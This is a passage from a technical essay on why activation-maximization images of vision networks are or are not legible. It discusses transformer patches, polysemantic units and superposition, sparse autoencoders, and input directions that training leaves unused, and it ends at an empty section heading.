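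Skip connections give the gradient short routes through the network, which keep it from fading and make deep networks easier to train. They don't remove the checkerboard patterns, because every route in ResNet50 still passes through a strided convolution and a pooling layer at the start of the network. Zhu and Cangelosi credit skip connections for the coherent shapes they saw in images from the deeper layers of a ResNet. They may be right, but they didn't compare the ResNet with the same network without skip connections.

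Transformers also have skip connections, so each block adds its output to the list of numbers it receives. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) point out in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* that an entry with a high value in one layer therefore tends to stay high in the next, and the images made to maximize that entry can look alike across layers.

### Patches and attention

A vision transformer, or ViT, cuts the image into square patches. ViT-B/16 uses patches of 16 × 16 pixels, which makes 196 of them in an image 224 pixels wide. It multiplies the pixels of each patch by a learned matrix E to get a list of numbers called an embedding. If gₚ is the gradient at the embedding of patch p, the gradient for that patch's pixels is

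Eᵀgₚ

A vision transformer applies the same embedding matrix E to every patch, so the gradient changes each patch by combining the same set of patch-sized patterns. The patches lie on a 16-pixel grid, and nothing in this step makes the patterns continuous across patch borders. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the vision transformer, reports that the main patterns look like plausible building blocks for the fine structure inside a patch.

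The patches then exchange information through attention, in which each patch takes a weighted average of information from all the others. A unit at one position in an early layer can therefore have a gradient for every pixel, whereas an early unit in a convolutional network depends only on a small window of the image.

Zhu and Cangelosi used gradient ascent to make small changes to photographs until a network gave a chosen wrong answer, and then amplified the changes tenfold. For ViT-B/16, the changes formed a grid or checkerboard, which was absent or weaker for ResNet50V2. They suggest that the transformer's patches cause the pattern. They let each pixel change five times as much for the transformer, so the comparison wasn't quite equal, but this difference alone would not obviously produce a grid.

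Random shifts should help against such patterns, because the boundaries between patches then fall in different places on the image at every step.

### What the images look like

Zhu and Cangelosi also applied one version of the Fourier method, with 1,000 steps, to four networks. This is how they describe the images for class outputs:

| Network | Parameters | Appearance |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 4.2 million | Clusters of repeated objects, such as several ladybirds |
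| InceptionV3 | 23.9 million | More coherent layout, colourful |
| ResNet50V2 | 25.6 million | High contrast, sharply separated shapes |
| ViT-B/16 | 86 million | Abstract and diffuse, without clear boundaries |

All four networks produced red and black spots for "ladybug" and orange and black wings for "monarch butterfly". Zhu and Cangelosi suggest that larger networks tend to produce more abstract images. But the largest network is also the only transformer, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from the effect of design. InceptionV3 and ResNet50V2 are almost the same size, yet their images look different.

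Other groups describe a similar decline with the Fourier method. According to Fel and colleagues, the method already required about a dozen random transformations on VGG. They suspect that it fails on recent networks because giving extra weight to low frequencies stops working in very deep networks. On ResNet50, their Fourier images were overexposed and showed mostly textures loosely related to the class. Görgün and colleagues found highly repetitive patterns with both the Fourier method and MACO, which fixes the strength of each frequency. They also say that most methods work poorly on ConvNeXt and transformers.

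The MACO paper also reports that its images became more abstract as the networks became more complex, apparently meaning from ResNet50 to a ViT to FlexiViT, a transformer trained to work with patches of several sizes. This observation is based on a page of images. The paper measures neither abstraction nor complexity, and its scores for similar networks don't follow the same order.

| Network | Fourier images that other classifiers recognised | MACO images that other classifiers recognised | FID of MACO images (lower is closer to photographs) |
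|---|---|---|---|
| ResNetV2 | 38% | 91% | 313 |
| ViT | 40% | 64% | 242 |
| FlexiViT | 40% | 81% | 231 |

The percentages are averages over six classifiers. With the Fourier method, the three networks are nearly tied. With MACO, the ResNet scores much higher on recognition, but all six classifiers are convolutional and may more easily recognise images made from another convolutional network. By FID, the network that is supposedly the most abstract produces the most realistic images.

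In their human study of MACO, Fel and colleagues found that people predicted the ViT's responses significantly less accurately than those of ResNet50 and VGG16. The odds of a correct answer were about 1.6 times as high for ResNet50 as for the ViT, and about 1.4 times as high for VGG16. However, these ratios cover all participants, including those who saw no synthetic images, and letting the gap between networks vary with the kind of image shown did not improve the statistical model's fit. The questions about the ViT may simply have been harder.

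### From edges to objects

In convolutional networks, images for early layers show edges and textures, and those for later layers show parts and whole objects. In GoogLeNet, the standard example, the image for one unit in a middle layer shows curves, and the image for one in a late layer shows balls from several sports. Zhu and Cangelosi describe the same progression in MobileNet, from stripes and gradients through honeycombs and spirals to fur, eyes and flower-like shapes.

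Görgün and colleagues got a comparable result for ResNet50 with a different method, VITAL, which makes an image whose activations are distributed like those of real photographs. When they matched only the early blocks, the image had the right colours and textures but little else. Matching deeper blocks added the object's shape but also more high-frequency noise, as one would expect if the gradient picks up artefacts when it passes back through more layers to the pixels.

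The progression also holds in transformers. Ghiasi and colleagues found that early features in ViT-B/32 were edges and textures, and late ones were objects. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports a similar pattern without relying on synthetic images. People labelled features from every layer of three transformers by looking at real images and patches. Colours and lines dominated the early layers, and recognisable concepts dominated the later ones.

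Some features in the same study respond to position, which the network can detect because it adds location information to each patch. Randomly shifting the image during optimization may work poorly for these features, because it favors patterns that activate a feature anywhere in the image.

Zhu and Cangelosi saw dots, stripes and fabric-like textures in the first two layers of ViT-B/16, and complex patterns spread over the whole image by the fifth layer. They conclude that transformers reach rich, global representations earlier than convolutional networks. But an image that looks globally organised doesn't show that the unit needs the whole image. Ghiasi and colleagues found that individual units in deep layers still responded to particular regions. One unit in layer 5, for instance, responded to the gravel around a lizard but not to the lizard itself.

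Only the last layer of ViT-B/16 was different. The network normally classifies an image from a special token separate from the image patches. When the researchers gave the classifier single patches from the last layer, it was right 75.75% of the time on average, compared with 84.20% normally. In that layer, all the patches carry much the same information, and a unit that responds to shopping carts is active almost everywhere in the image.

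Training also affects the late layers. In CLIP transformers, which learn from captions, Ghiasi and colleagues found a unit whose synthetic image resembled skulls and tombstones. The photographs that activated it most included bloody weapons and zombies. They saw no units for such broad themes in transformers trained only to classify.

### Where to look inside a transformer

Ghiasi and colleagues' main contribution was finding a part of the transformer that gives usable images. Each of the 12 blocks in ViT-B/16 has an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer. The network represents a patch by 768 numbers almost everywhere, but the feed-forward layer expands them to 3,072, applies a fixed function called GELU, and reduces them to 768 again.

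Ghiasi and colleagues first made images that maximized the queries, keys and values, the numbers attention uses to calculate its weights and averages. High-frequency patterns dominated these images, particularly in deep layers. Images made for the 3,072 numbers after the GELU were much clearer. The researchers think the narrower layers pack too many features into each number.

Zhu and Cangelosi targeted the 768-number representation when they made their images of intermediate layers, and some of the abstraction they attribute to the transformer may come from that choice. But it can't explain their class images, which targeted the same kind of output in every network.

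To make an image, Ghiasi and colleagues add up the unit's activation over all patches, which gives a(x), and look for

x* = arg max Σₖ [a(τₖ(x)) − λ TV(τₖ(x))]

TV is total variation, and the τₖ are eight random alterations of the image. Each alteration shifts the image by up to 32 pixels, rescales and offsets its colour channels, and adds random noise to every pixel. The noise's standard deviation falls from 0.5 to zero over 400 steps. Generating an image takes at most 90 seconds. The researchers applied the method to 38 transformers of several designs.

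The noise is the step that Zimmermann and colleagues found hard to justify, calling it in effect a random search. That seems too strong. According to the published formula, the noise goes into the copies that enter the network, not into the image itself, and the program still follows the gradient. The search therefore climbs the average activation over many nearby images. Suppose the activation varies with one pixel value v as sin(ωv). Averaging over Gaussian noise ε with standard deviation σ gives

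E[sin(ω(v + ε))] = exp(−σ²ω²/2) sin(ωv)

With σ = 0.5, a response that repeats whenever v changes by 5 keeps 82% of its strength, but one that repeats whenever v changes by 0.5 almost disappears. The noise suppresses peaks that depend on exact pixel values, much as random shifts suppress patterns that depend on exact positions. MACO adds far less noise for a similar purpose.

The objection is still partly valid. If the images are readable only with strong noise, using them to identify a unit's real preferences assumes that those preferences persist under the noise. Ghiasi and colleagues support their images with real photographs, as in the gravel example, but they didn't test whether people could use the images to predict a unit's response.

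They also found that removing high frequencies from photographs reduced accuracy much less for transformers than for ResNets. Yet Fel and colleagues found far too much high-frequency energy in the Fourier images for a ViT. The two findings are compatible, because a network can classify photographs without relying much on fine detail and still respond to strong artificial patterns that no photograph contains. The noise in the Fourier images is therefore a poor guide to what the transformer normally uses.

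### Five networks and four methods

The supplement to *VITAL* has the broadest comparison of network designs, repeating the CLIP naming test on five networks. Besides the methods described earlier, Görgün and colleagues tested Plug-In Inversion (PII), from which Ghiasi and colleagues had adapted some of their alterations. The table gives the share of images that CLIP named correctly.

| Network | Fourier | MACO | PII | VITAL |
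|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 6.7% | 12.9% | 17.5% | 66.6% |
| DenseNet121 | 4.9% | 9.3% | 11.0% | 58.7% |
| ConvNeXt-base | 2.8% | 7.2% | 2.0% | 63.5% |
| ViT-L-16 | 1.7% | 3.9% | 15.7% | 68.2% |
| ViT-L-32 | 10.3% | 17.5% | 38.5% | 56.0% |

Transformers are not always worse. With the Fourier method and MACO, one transformer ranks first and the other last. Their designs differ mainly in patch width, which is 32 pixels in ViT-L-32 and 16 in ViT-L-16.

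The advantage of larger patches may be partly an artefact, because the version of CLIP used to evaluate the images also uses 32-pixel patches. But FID scores based on ResNet50 show the same advantage. MACO's images for ViT-L-32 had an FID of 281, compared with 361 to 419 for the other four networks. One possible reason is that ViT-L-32 compresses the 3,072 values in each patch to 1,024 numbers. At any step, the gradient can change a patch in at most 1,024 independent ways, which might act as a mild built-in prior. The smaller patches have only 768 values each, so they don't have this restriction.

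A network can respond strongly to an image that is not legible. ConvNeXt-base assigned the intended class to 60% of its own Fourier images, compared with 21% for ResNet50, but CLIP could identify only 2.8% of the ConvNeXt-base images.

VITAL reverses the order of the two transformers. Its ViT-L-32 images for "scorpion" and "water snake" did not clearly show either animal, and its high scores depend heavily on the photographs whose statistics it copies. But VITAL changes the pixels by following gradients back through the same patches, strides and skip connections as the other methods. Its results therefore show that those layers don't prevent a search from building a legible image if the target specifies enough of what the image should contain.

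### The network or the method

The table allows a rough comparison of how much the method and the network each affect CLIP's success rate. I exclude VITAL because its images take so much from photographs. Across the other three methods, the success rate for a given network varies by a factor of between 2.3 (DenseNet121) and 9.4 (ViT-L-16). With a given method, it varies across networks by a factor of between 4.5 (MACO) and about 20 (PII). The network clearly matters, but its age doesn't predict the result, because a transformer has the best score with all three methods.

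Much of the trouble with transformers probably comes from using methods built for older networks. PII, developed partly for transformers, raised the score of ViT-L-16 from 1.7% to 15.7%, close to PII's score for ResNet50. Choosing the wrong target also partly explains the poor images from attention layers.

The evidence that poor images are due to the network is strongest for ConvNeXt. It scored below ResNet50 with every method in the table, and its images were worse with PII than with the Fourier method. ConvNeXt also did worse than GoogLeNet in the study by Zimmermann and colleagues, though the difference may not be significant.

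Even there, architecture may not be the cause, because these networks are also trained with different recipes, which can affect the images. The MACO team, for example, noticed phantom objects in images from a ViT and attributed them to the altered colours in its training photographs. To isolate the effect of architecture, researchers would have to train several networks on the same photographs with the same recipe, changing one component at a time, such as the skip connections or the way the network shrinks its feature maps.

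FlexiViT works with several patch sizes, so a researcher could test for artefacts caused by the patches by visualizing the same unit at each size, without retraining the model. The spacing of these artefacts should change with the patch size, while the features the unit detects should stay much the same.

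## Several features in one unit

Within one network, the same search can give a clear image for one unit and a confusing image for the next. A common explanation is that the confusing image shows several things at once, because the unit responds to several things. If rich training data make such units more common, this would also explain why simple data might give clearer pictures. The argument has four steps:

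1. Richer data contain more features, and their classes vary more.
2. A network has a limited number of units, so some units have to respond to more than one thing.
3. The image that activates such a unit most is a blend of those things.
4. Simpler data contain fewer features and more uniform classes, so their images avoid this blending.

### Facets and unrelated features

The "grocery store" output of an ImageNet classifier has to respond to both rows of produce and storefronts. These look very different, but they are facets of one concept. A polysemantic unit responds to unrelated features. *Feature Visualization* shows a GoogLeNet unit that responds to cat and fox faces and also to car bodies.

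An output unit has several facets because of how people label images. If people give images of produce and storefronts the same label, the output unit for that label has to respond to both, however many units the network has. A shortage of units could therefore explain only why a unit responds to both cats and cars.

It is not always clear whether a unit detects several features or one broad feature. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, describe a unit in the sixth layer of CaffeNet whose synthetic image looks like a cross between a turtle and a scuba diver. The 15 photographs that activate it most include turtles and divers, but also whales and sharks. The unit may be a mixture of several detectors, or a single detector for "something underwater". The researchers tried two other methods of tracing the unit's response back to the pixels, but neither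 settled the question.

### One image per facet

Nguyen and colleagues suspected that class images come out muddled because nothing tells the search which facet to draw. One area of the picture may then develop towards a red pepper and another towards a green one. Their remedy changes only the starting point:

1. Take the roughly 1,300 training photographs of a class and record the 4,096 activations that each one causes in a late layer.
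2. Compress these lists of activations to two numbers per photograph, so that similar photographs lie close together on a map.
3. Divide the map into ten clusters.
4. Average the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster.
5. Run activation maximization from each average instead of from noise.

For "grocery store", this gave separate images of produce, a scene with a cashier and the front of the shop. For "movie theater", it gave images of rows of seats and of the building from outside, by day and by night. The images had more natural colours and fewer scattered fragments than earlier ones. CaffeNet's most confident labels for two of the grocery store images were "custard apple" and "fig", which is reasonable because many photographs in that class show fruit.

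The researchers also applied the method to units inside the network. They saw no clear facets in the first two layers. From the third layer on, a unit's facets differed increasingly with depth, first in rotation and colour and later in the number and kind of objects. If facets blur the images, the blur should be worst for units in deeper layers.

Part of the improvement may come from the photographs, since each average already has the colours and rough layout of its facet. But the finished images were not simply copies of the averages. The cheeseburger in one finished image was smaller than in its average, and a search that started from stuffed peppers did not produce a proper image of them. The researchers also choose the number of facets, because the method always returns one image per cluster.

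### Images that have to differ

The diversity term in *Feature Visualization*, which revealed the fur detector described earlier, needs no photographs. For each of the images it optimises together, the program calculates a table G, whose entry for channels i and j is

Gᵢⱼ = Σ hᵢ(p) hⱼ(p)

where hᵢ(p) is the activation of channel i at position p. An entry is large when two channels are active in the same places. The program treats each table as one long list of numbers and adds a penalty for similar tables to the objective:

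−Σ cos(Gₐ, G_b), over all pairs of different images a and b

Suppose there are two positions and two channels, one for fur and one for eyes. If both channels have activation 1 at the same position and 0 at the other, all four entries of G are 1. Moving both activations to the other position leaves G unchanged, so the term does not reward shifting a picture sideways. If the fur is at one position and the eye at the other, G has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and its cosine with the first G falls from 1 to 0.71. The term therefore rewards new combinations of textures and parts.

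The method produced four different curved patterns for one unit and several kinds of ball for another. Olah and colleagues also used it to reveal the unit that responds to cats, foxes and cars. But pushing the images to differ can add irrelevant details, such as eyes, and may not divide them the way a person would. For example, the ball images did not cleanly separate footballs from golf balls or tennis balls. Nguyen and colleagues' clustering divides the facets more naturally, but it can find only facets that appear in the photographs.

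### When the best image is a mixture

Both remedies assume that an ordinary search tends to mix facets. Whether it does depends on how the unit combines its inputs, as an invented example shows. Take k templates w₁ to wₖ, each of length 1 and all perpendicular to each other, and a unit that adds up its positive responses to them:

a(x) = Σ max(0, wᵢ·x), with ‖x‖ = 1

Because all the lengths are 1, each wᵢ·x is the cosine of the angle between the image and a template. The squares of these cosines add up to at most 1, so their sum is largest when they are all equal. The best image is

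x* = (w₁ + … + wₖ)/√k

The mixture of k templates has a cosine of 1/√k with each template and gives an activation of √k, while any pure template gives an activation of 1. With four templates, the mixture's activation is 2 and its cosine with each template is 0.5. With 100 templates, the activation is 10 and each cosine is 0.1, so a viewer would have little chance of recognising any of them.

Now suppose that the unit takes the largest response instead:

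a(x) = max(w₁·x, …, wₖ·x)

A pure template still gives 1, but the four-way mixture gives only 0.5. The best image therefore shows one template clearly and nothing of the other three, even though this unit responds to as many templates as the first one.

A small change to the adding unit has a similar effect. If the unit adds only the part of each response above 0.5, the four-way mixture gives 0 and a pure template gives 0.5. Neurons in real networks have constants that can act as such thresholds, so maximizing even a unit that adds up its inputs may not produce a blend.

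The mixture can also be a collage, because templates that occupy different parts of the image share no pixels and are therefore perpendicular. This fits the class images that show a red pepper in one area and a green one in another.

### Do real images blend?

When a search starts halfway between two templates, the example's adding unit leads it towards an even mixture, whereas the unit that takes the maximum leads it towards whichever template matches slightly better. For searches of this kind in their supplement, Nguyen and colleagues picked two photographs from different clusters of the same class, made eight intermediate blends, and started a search from each.

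The searches often produced one facet or the other rather than a hybrid. Searches that started from blends of an ostrich's head against the sky and ostriches on a distant plain produced one type of scene or the other. Those that started from blends of a stuffed pepper and a cut one produced a whole pepper, which was neither. This is evidence against the third step of the argument, at least for class outputs. However, it covers only three classes, and starting from two overlaid photographs differs from starting from noise, where different areas of the image can develop independently.

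*Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) gives the best example of unrelated features in one unit. A channel near the end of a ResNet-50 matters for both "digital clock" and "cauliflower", and its MACO image shows parts of clocks together with patterns from cauliflowers.

A channel that matters for two classes may detect a feature they share, as with two breeds of dog. To distinguish such channels from polysemantic ones, Hesse and colleagues measured how much each channel in the previous layer contributes to the response for each class. If the channel detects one shared feature, the two lists of contributions should be similar. The researchers count a channel as polysemantic if the cosine similarity between the lists is below 0.5, and for clocks and cauliflowers it was 0.47.

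They then split the channel into three. One copy loses the connections that mainly serve cauliflowers, and another loses those that mainly serve clocks. Both copies keep the connections that serve neither class in particular, so the network subtracts a third channel containing only these connections to avoid counting them twice. Combined this way, the three channels reproduce the original, and the network's predictions stay the same.

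After the split, the MACO images showed the clock and the cauliflower more separately, though traces of cauliflower remained in the clock image. Across all the channels that met the criterion, each new channel had 114% or 125% of the original activation for its own class and −9% or −21% for the other. This shows directly that a polysemantic unit can produce a blended image and that separating its inputs can make the image clearer. But the percentages measure only activations, and the evidence about the images comes from a single hand-picked channel. An earlier method, *PURE* (2024), also separates a unit's features by the parts of the network that produce them, but it illustrates the results with real photographs, so it doesn't show whether synthetic images improve.

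### Superposition

The second step of the argument says that a shortage of units forces features to share them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues built a small model of how this could happen in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). It compresses a list of features x into a shorter list h and then tries to recover the original:

h = Wx

x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

In one version, five features have to pass through two neurons. If the features are often active together, the model does best by keeping the two most important and dropping the rest. If each is rarely active, it can keep all five by giving them directions at equal angles in the plane, like the corners of a pentagon. This is called superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units.

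This arrangement makes the features interfere with one another. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, and the cosine of 72° is 0.31. When only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, the model's first estimate is 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for each of its neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. Adding a constant b of −0.31 removes the false signals and leaves 0.69 for feature 1. But when features 1 and 3 are active together, they largely cancel. The first estimate is then 0.19 for each of them and 0.62 for feature 2, which is absent. The scheme works only if such coincidences are rare. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need directions with less interference.

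A neuron that points along feature 1 also responds to features 2 and 5, with weights of 0.31. If the total strength of the features is fixed, the input that activates the neuron most contains some of all three. Superposition in a layer thus produces polysemantic units and, under this simple rule, blended images.

In their review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), Bereska and Gavves list three assumptions of the model: concepts are sparse, they far outnumber neurons, and some matter more than others. Photographs plausibly meet all three. Most contain neither a clock nor a cauliflower, for example, and very few contain both. Images of digits fit less well, because there are few kinds of stroke and most images contain several. A network trained on digits should therefore have less superposition, unless it also has far fewer units.

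Lecomte and colleagues argued in 2023 that units can also become polysemantic by accident, even when there are enough units for every feature to have its own. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes their result as showing that training can settle on polysemantic units even when the task doesn't require them. If so, simpler training data would not guarantee that each unit represents only one feature.

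Some units in vision networks remain interpretable despite superposition. Olah and colleagues also visualized random directions, or random weighted combinations of units. Many of these seemed interpretable, but less often than single units did. If features lay in directions unrelated to the units, single units should not have seemed interpretable more often than random directions.

### Are wider layers clearer?

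If a shortage of units is the cause, layers with more units should have clearer units. Zimmermann and colleagues tested this with their automatic interpretability score in the study of 835 networks. They measured the width of each layer relative to its network, sorted the layers into five groups by this relative width and averaged the scores in each group.

For convolutional and linear layers, wider groups scored higher, with a Pearson correlation of 0.94, but this was calculated from only five averages, which hide the variation between layers within each group. The rank correlation, which uses only the order of the groups, was 0.70, and a random ordering of five values reaches that level about 12% of the time. For batch normalization layers, which rescale the activations of other layers, the Pearson correlation was only 0.41. The differences were also small, with averages from roughly 0.82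 to 0.88.

Depth may explain part of the pattern, because later layers tend to be wider and the same study found that scores rise with depth through most of a network. The researchers acknowledge this and treat the result as a hint that widening layers could help while adding layers would not. The study also compares layers within the same network, so it doesn't show what happens when a whole network becomes wider. A wider network might use the extra units to represent more features instead of separating the ones it had, which would fit the earlier human trials, where total size brought no benefit. All the scores come from dataset examples, so the effect of width on synthetic images remains untested.

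### Separating the features with sparse autoencoders

If features lie in directions that don't match the units, a researcher can look for the directions instead. A sparse autoencoder turns a layer's activations h into a usually much longer list of features z, and then reconstructs the activations from it as ĥ. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second pushes most features to zero for any one photograph, in the hope that each feature will then correspond to one thing.

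In the 2024 study, Zimmermann and colleagues found no systematic gain from this. They trained two kinds of sparse autoencoder on a layer of GoogLeNet whose own units averaged 0.912, and the features scored about the same. An improvement was hard to find there because GoogLeNet's units already score unusually well. On a ResNet-50 layer whose units averaged only 0.854, the features scored between 0.892 and 0.922, depending on the value of λ. The autoencoder with the most active features per input (233) scored lowest, and one with 41 scored highest.

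That is a large gain, given how little the averages of whole networks differ. Superposition predicts it, because a layer whose units mix more features has more to gain from separating them. But the result comes from a single layer, where the autoencoders had ten times as many features as the layer had units, and a feature that fires for only a few near-identical photographs could score well without explaining much of what the network does.

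Later studies disagree about how well the method works on images, partly because they measure different things. Pach, Karthik and colleagues score a feature by the similarity of the images that activate it in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025). When people compared two sets of images and picked the one with the clearer common theme, their choice matched the score in 79.0% of cases.

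Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, compared that score with a stricter test. A language model receives captions for small patches of five images that strongly activate a feature, along with the activation at each patch, and generates an explanation of the feature. A language model then uses only that explanation and new captions to predict the activations in ten other images, five of which are random. The feature's score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. Chiaburu and colleagues checked this measure in a user study, and found that the usual metrics, including Pach and colleagues' score, the number of active features and reconstruction accuracy, correlated neither with it nor with each other. An autoencoder can therefore meet its training goals without producing features that people understand.

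Separating features also didn't make all networks equally easy to understand. In their 2026 study, Colin and colleagues used sparse autoencoders on all six transformers so that each feature would represent a single concept. People still located features in new photographs better with the larger of the two transformers trained on labelled images than with any of the four foundation models, which are general-purpose models trained in other ways. They also did better with networks whose features were active in small, compact areas. Either the autoencoders left some concepts mixed, or something else makes features hard to understand, plausibly how widely they spread across the image.

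### Synthetic images of separated features

Few of these studies look at activation maximization, but *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) does. Flovik trained a sparse autoencoder on the 512 activations just before the output of a ResNet-18, which had been trained on Imagenette, a selection of ten ImageNet classes. He then searched for an image that activates one feature, with penalties on total variation and large pixel values and the usual random shifts, rotations and rescaling. For a feature associated with golf balls, circular shapes emerged from the noise and became objects with a golf ball's dimpled texture.

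The image is readable, but *SALVE* shows no image of an ordinary unit from the same layer. The feature is also close to a class detector, since golf balls are one of the ten classes. Earlier methods already produced readable images for class outputs. The experiment therefore shows that activation maximization can work on such features, but it doesn't show that the method works better on them than on ordinary units.

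Flovik's experiments also come closest to testing the effect of richer data. He repeated the analysis on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and found that features overlapped more between classes than on Imagenette. One feature, for example, was strongly active for "baby", "boy" and "girl". This overlap may not support the first two steps of the argument, because babies, boys and girls have a lot in common and the feature may detect a single thing that they share. Flovik also kept the autoencoder's settings from the ten-class experiment, and he suspects that a better autoencoder would separate the features more cleanly.

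Flovik's results suggest that batch size matters as well as the data. When he trained the ResNet-18 on the same ten classes in small batches of 8 to 16 images, he could make the network fail on any class by weakening that class's main feature. With batches of 64 to 128, this worked for only some of the classes. He thinks large batches lead to more entangled features, though he did not test this directly. If he is right, two networks trained on identical data could differ in how much their units mix features.

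The CoinRun network is the hardest case for the fourth step. Its synthetic images were unreadable, even though mixing seems to have been limited, since most of its object features were close to a single channel. Blending can explain a confused image of clocks and cauliflowers, but not an image with nothing recognisable in it. If the diversity hypothesis is right, simple data can even be a disadvantage.

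## Input directions that the training data leave free

Activation maximization can produce an unreadable image even for a unit that detects a single thing, as in the CoinRun network. One possible reason is that training determines a network's behaviour only on images like those in the training data. A colour screen of 64 × 64 pixels is a list of 12,288 numbers, and almost every such list looks like static. The training data contain no static, so the network's response to it is a by-product of the random starting weights and of what the network learned from real screens. Activation maximization can choose any of these lists. If a meaningless pattern activates the unit more than any real screen does, the search will move towards that pattern.

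### Weights that training never changes

A linear unit, a(x) = w·x, shows how this can happen. The numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose gradient descent trains the unit without weight decay, a common addition that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. The output for a training image xᵢ changes with w at the rate xᵢ, so each step only adds multiples of training images to the weights:

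wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η Σ cᵢ xᵢ

Here η is the step size and cᵢ depends on the unit's error on image i. If a direction is perpendicular to every training image, the sum has no component along it, so the component of w in that direction keeps its random starting value. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) uses this fact to prove that small changes to an input along such directions can make a linear classifier misclassify it.

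The leftover noise is perpendicular to the training images, so it has no effect on the unit's response to them. But the best image of a given length points along the whole of w, noise included. Let the learned part of w have a squared length of 1, and let each unused direction add 0.001. With n unused directions, the learned part supplies this share of the best image's energy, or sum of squared pixel values:

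1/(1 + 0.001n)

With 600 unused directions, the share is 62.5%. If the data are 64 × 64 colour screens that span only 500 directions, 11,788 directions are unused and the share is 7.8%. The image in the second case would look like static, even if the unit worked perfectly on real screens.

The search has worked in this case. Among images of length 1, the noisy one gives an activation of √12.788, or about 3.6, while a clean picture of the learned part gives 1. The noise activates the unit, but only in images that do not occur in the data.

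### Digits, small photographs and game screens

Real datasets leave many directions almost unused. In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) found that 153 of 784 directions hold 95% of the variance in MNIST, and 216 of 3,072 do in CIFAR-10. The table applies the illustration to these counts and to the invented figure of 500 for game screens.

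| Data | Unused directions | Learned share, 0.001 per direction | Learned share, 1/d per direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 631 of 784 | 61% | 55% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,856 of 3,072 | 26% | 52% |
| Game screens | 11,788 of 12,288 | 7.8% | 51% |

With a fixed amount of noise per direction, digits should give much clearer images than small photographs, and game screens should give the least clear. The last column uses a more realistic assumption, based on a standard way of choosing starting weights that Melamed and colleagues describe. Each direction gets an average squared weight of 1/d, where d is the number of input values, so larger images start with less noise in each direction and the differences between datasets almost vanish. The learned part may also differ in size between datasets, which could widen the gap again or reverse it. The illustration therefore explains why noise can survive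 training, but it doesn't establish that simple data or small images leave less of it.

The counts are approximate too. The remaining directions hold 5% of the variance, so training does change the weights along them, only slowly.

Melamed and colleagues extend the argument to a network with one hidden layer, of which only the first set of weights is trained. Suppose the data leave n of d directions completely unused, and k of the m hidden neurons are active for a given image. With high probability, the part of the gradient that lies in the unused directions has a length of at least

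√(kn/(2md))

With half the neurons active, this value is 0.45 for the MNIST row of the table and 0.49 for the game screens. The result again depends on the fraction of unused directions, which is large in both cases.

They also tested the idea on MNIST digits, reduced to 32 directions. They trained a three-layer network on these and measured how far they had to move 200 images to change the network's labels. When the first layer started with smaller weights, they had to move the images further in the unused directions, while the distance within the data's own directions hardly changed. This is good evidence that leftover starting weights affect real networks. The experiment didn't include synthetic images, but the same design would suit them. In the illustration with game screens, dividing the starting weights by 10 divides the noise energy by 100 and raises the learned share from 7.8% to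 89%.

### Weight decay and patches

Most image networks are trained with weight decay, which removes this kind of noise. Nothing opposes the decay in the unused directions, so each step multiplies the weights there by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the strength of the decay. With ηλ = 0.00005, the leftover weights fall to 61% of their starting size after 10,000 steps and to 0.7% after 100,000. If the learned part keeps its length, its share of the game-screen image rises from 7.8% to 19% and then to more than 99.9%. Leftover noise should therefore matter most in networks trained briefly or with weak decay.

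The argument changes for convolutional layers because a filter receives only one small patch of the image at a time. Training adds multiples of these patches to the filter's weights, so the directions it leaves free depend on how varied the patches are. A colour filter of 5 × 5 pixels has 75 weights, whatever the size of the image. Even a game with few sprites may supply 75 linearly independent patches, because each sprite appears at many different offsets within the filter's view. If so, training leaves no direction in the first layer strictly unused, but it will have little influence on how the filter responds to rare combinations of pixels.

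In deeper layers, the "patches" are combinations of activations from the layer below. If certain combinations never occur in a game, training does not determine the network's response to them, but a search over pixels may still produce them. This would fit the CoinRun network, whose images were readable in the first layer but looked like clouds in later ones. However, Melamed and colleagues leave convolutional networks to future work, and the variety of patches in digits, games and photographs still needs to be measured.

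Counting patches instead of whole images also changes the predictions. ImageNet networks give some of the most readable images in the literature, but if whole images were what mattered, theirs should be almost unreadable. An input of 227 × 227 colour pixels has 154,587 values, and even if the photographs used 10,000 directions, the learned share at 0.001 per direction would be 0.7%. If patches are what matter, photographs should leave the least freedom, because they contain patches of nearly every kind, and game screens, with flat areas and a few repeated edges, should leave the most. Digits are harder to place, because their patches vary little but a grey filter has only a third as many weights as a colour one.

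The free-directions argument therefore favours simple data only when "simple" means small images and the network is fully connected. For convolutional networks, it favours varied data, as the diversity hypothesis does.

### The link to adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed very slightly in order to make a network give the wrong answer. It comes from the same gradient as a feature visualization. A lemma in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) gives the linear case. If a classifier changes its answer where w·x + b = 0, the shortest change that takes an image x to that boundary runs along w and has length

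|w·x + b|/‖w‖

The synthetic image x* also points along w, so for a linear unit, the adversarial change and the feature visualization differ only in scale and possibly in sign.

Leftover noise makes the unit easier to fool. If a real screen has an activation of 1 and b is zero, an attacker has to move the screen a distance of 1 to reach the boundary when there is no noise. In the example with 11,788 unused directions, ‖w‖ is about 3.6 and the distance falls to 0.28. For their one-hidden-layer network, Melamed and colleagues also prove that if the unused directions sufficiently outnumber the hidden neurons, and enough of those neurons are active, a single direction works for every image in the data's subspace, although the required size of the change varies.

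### Noise that carries information

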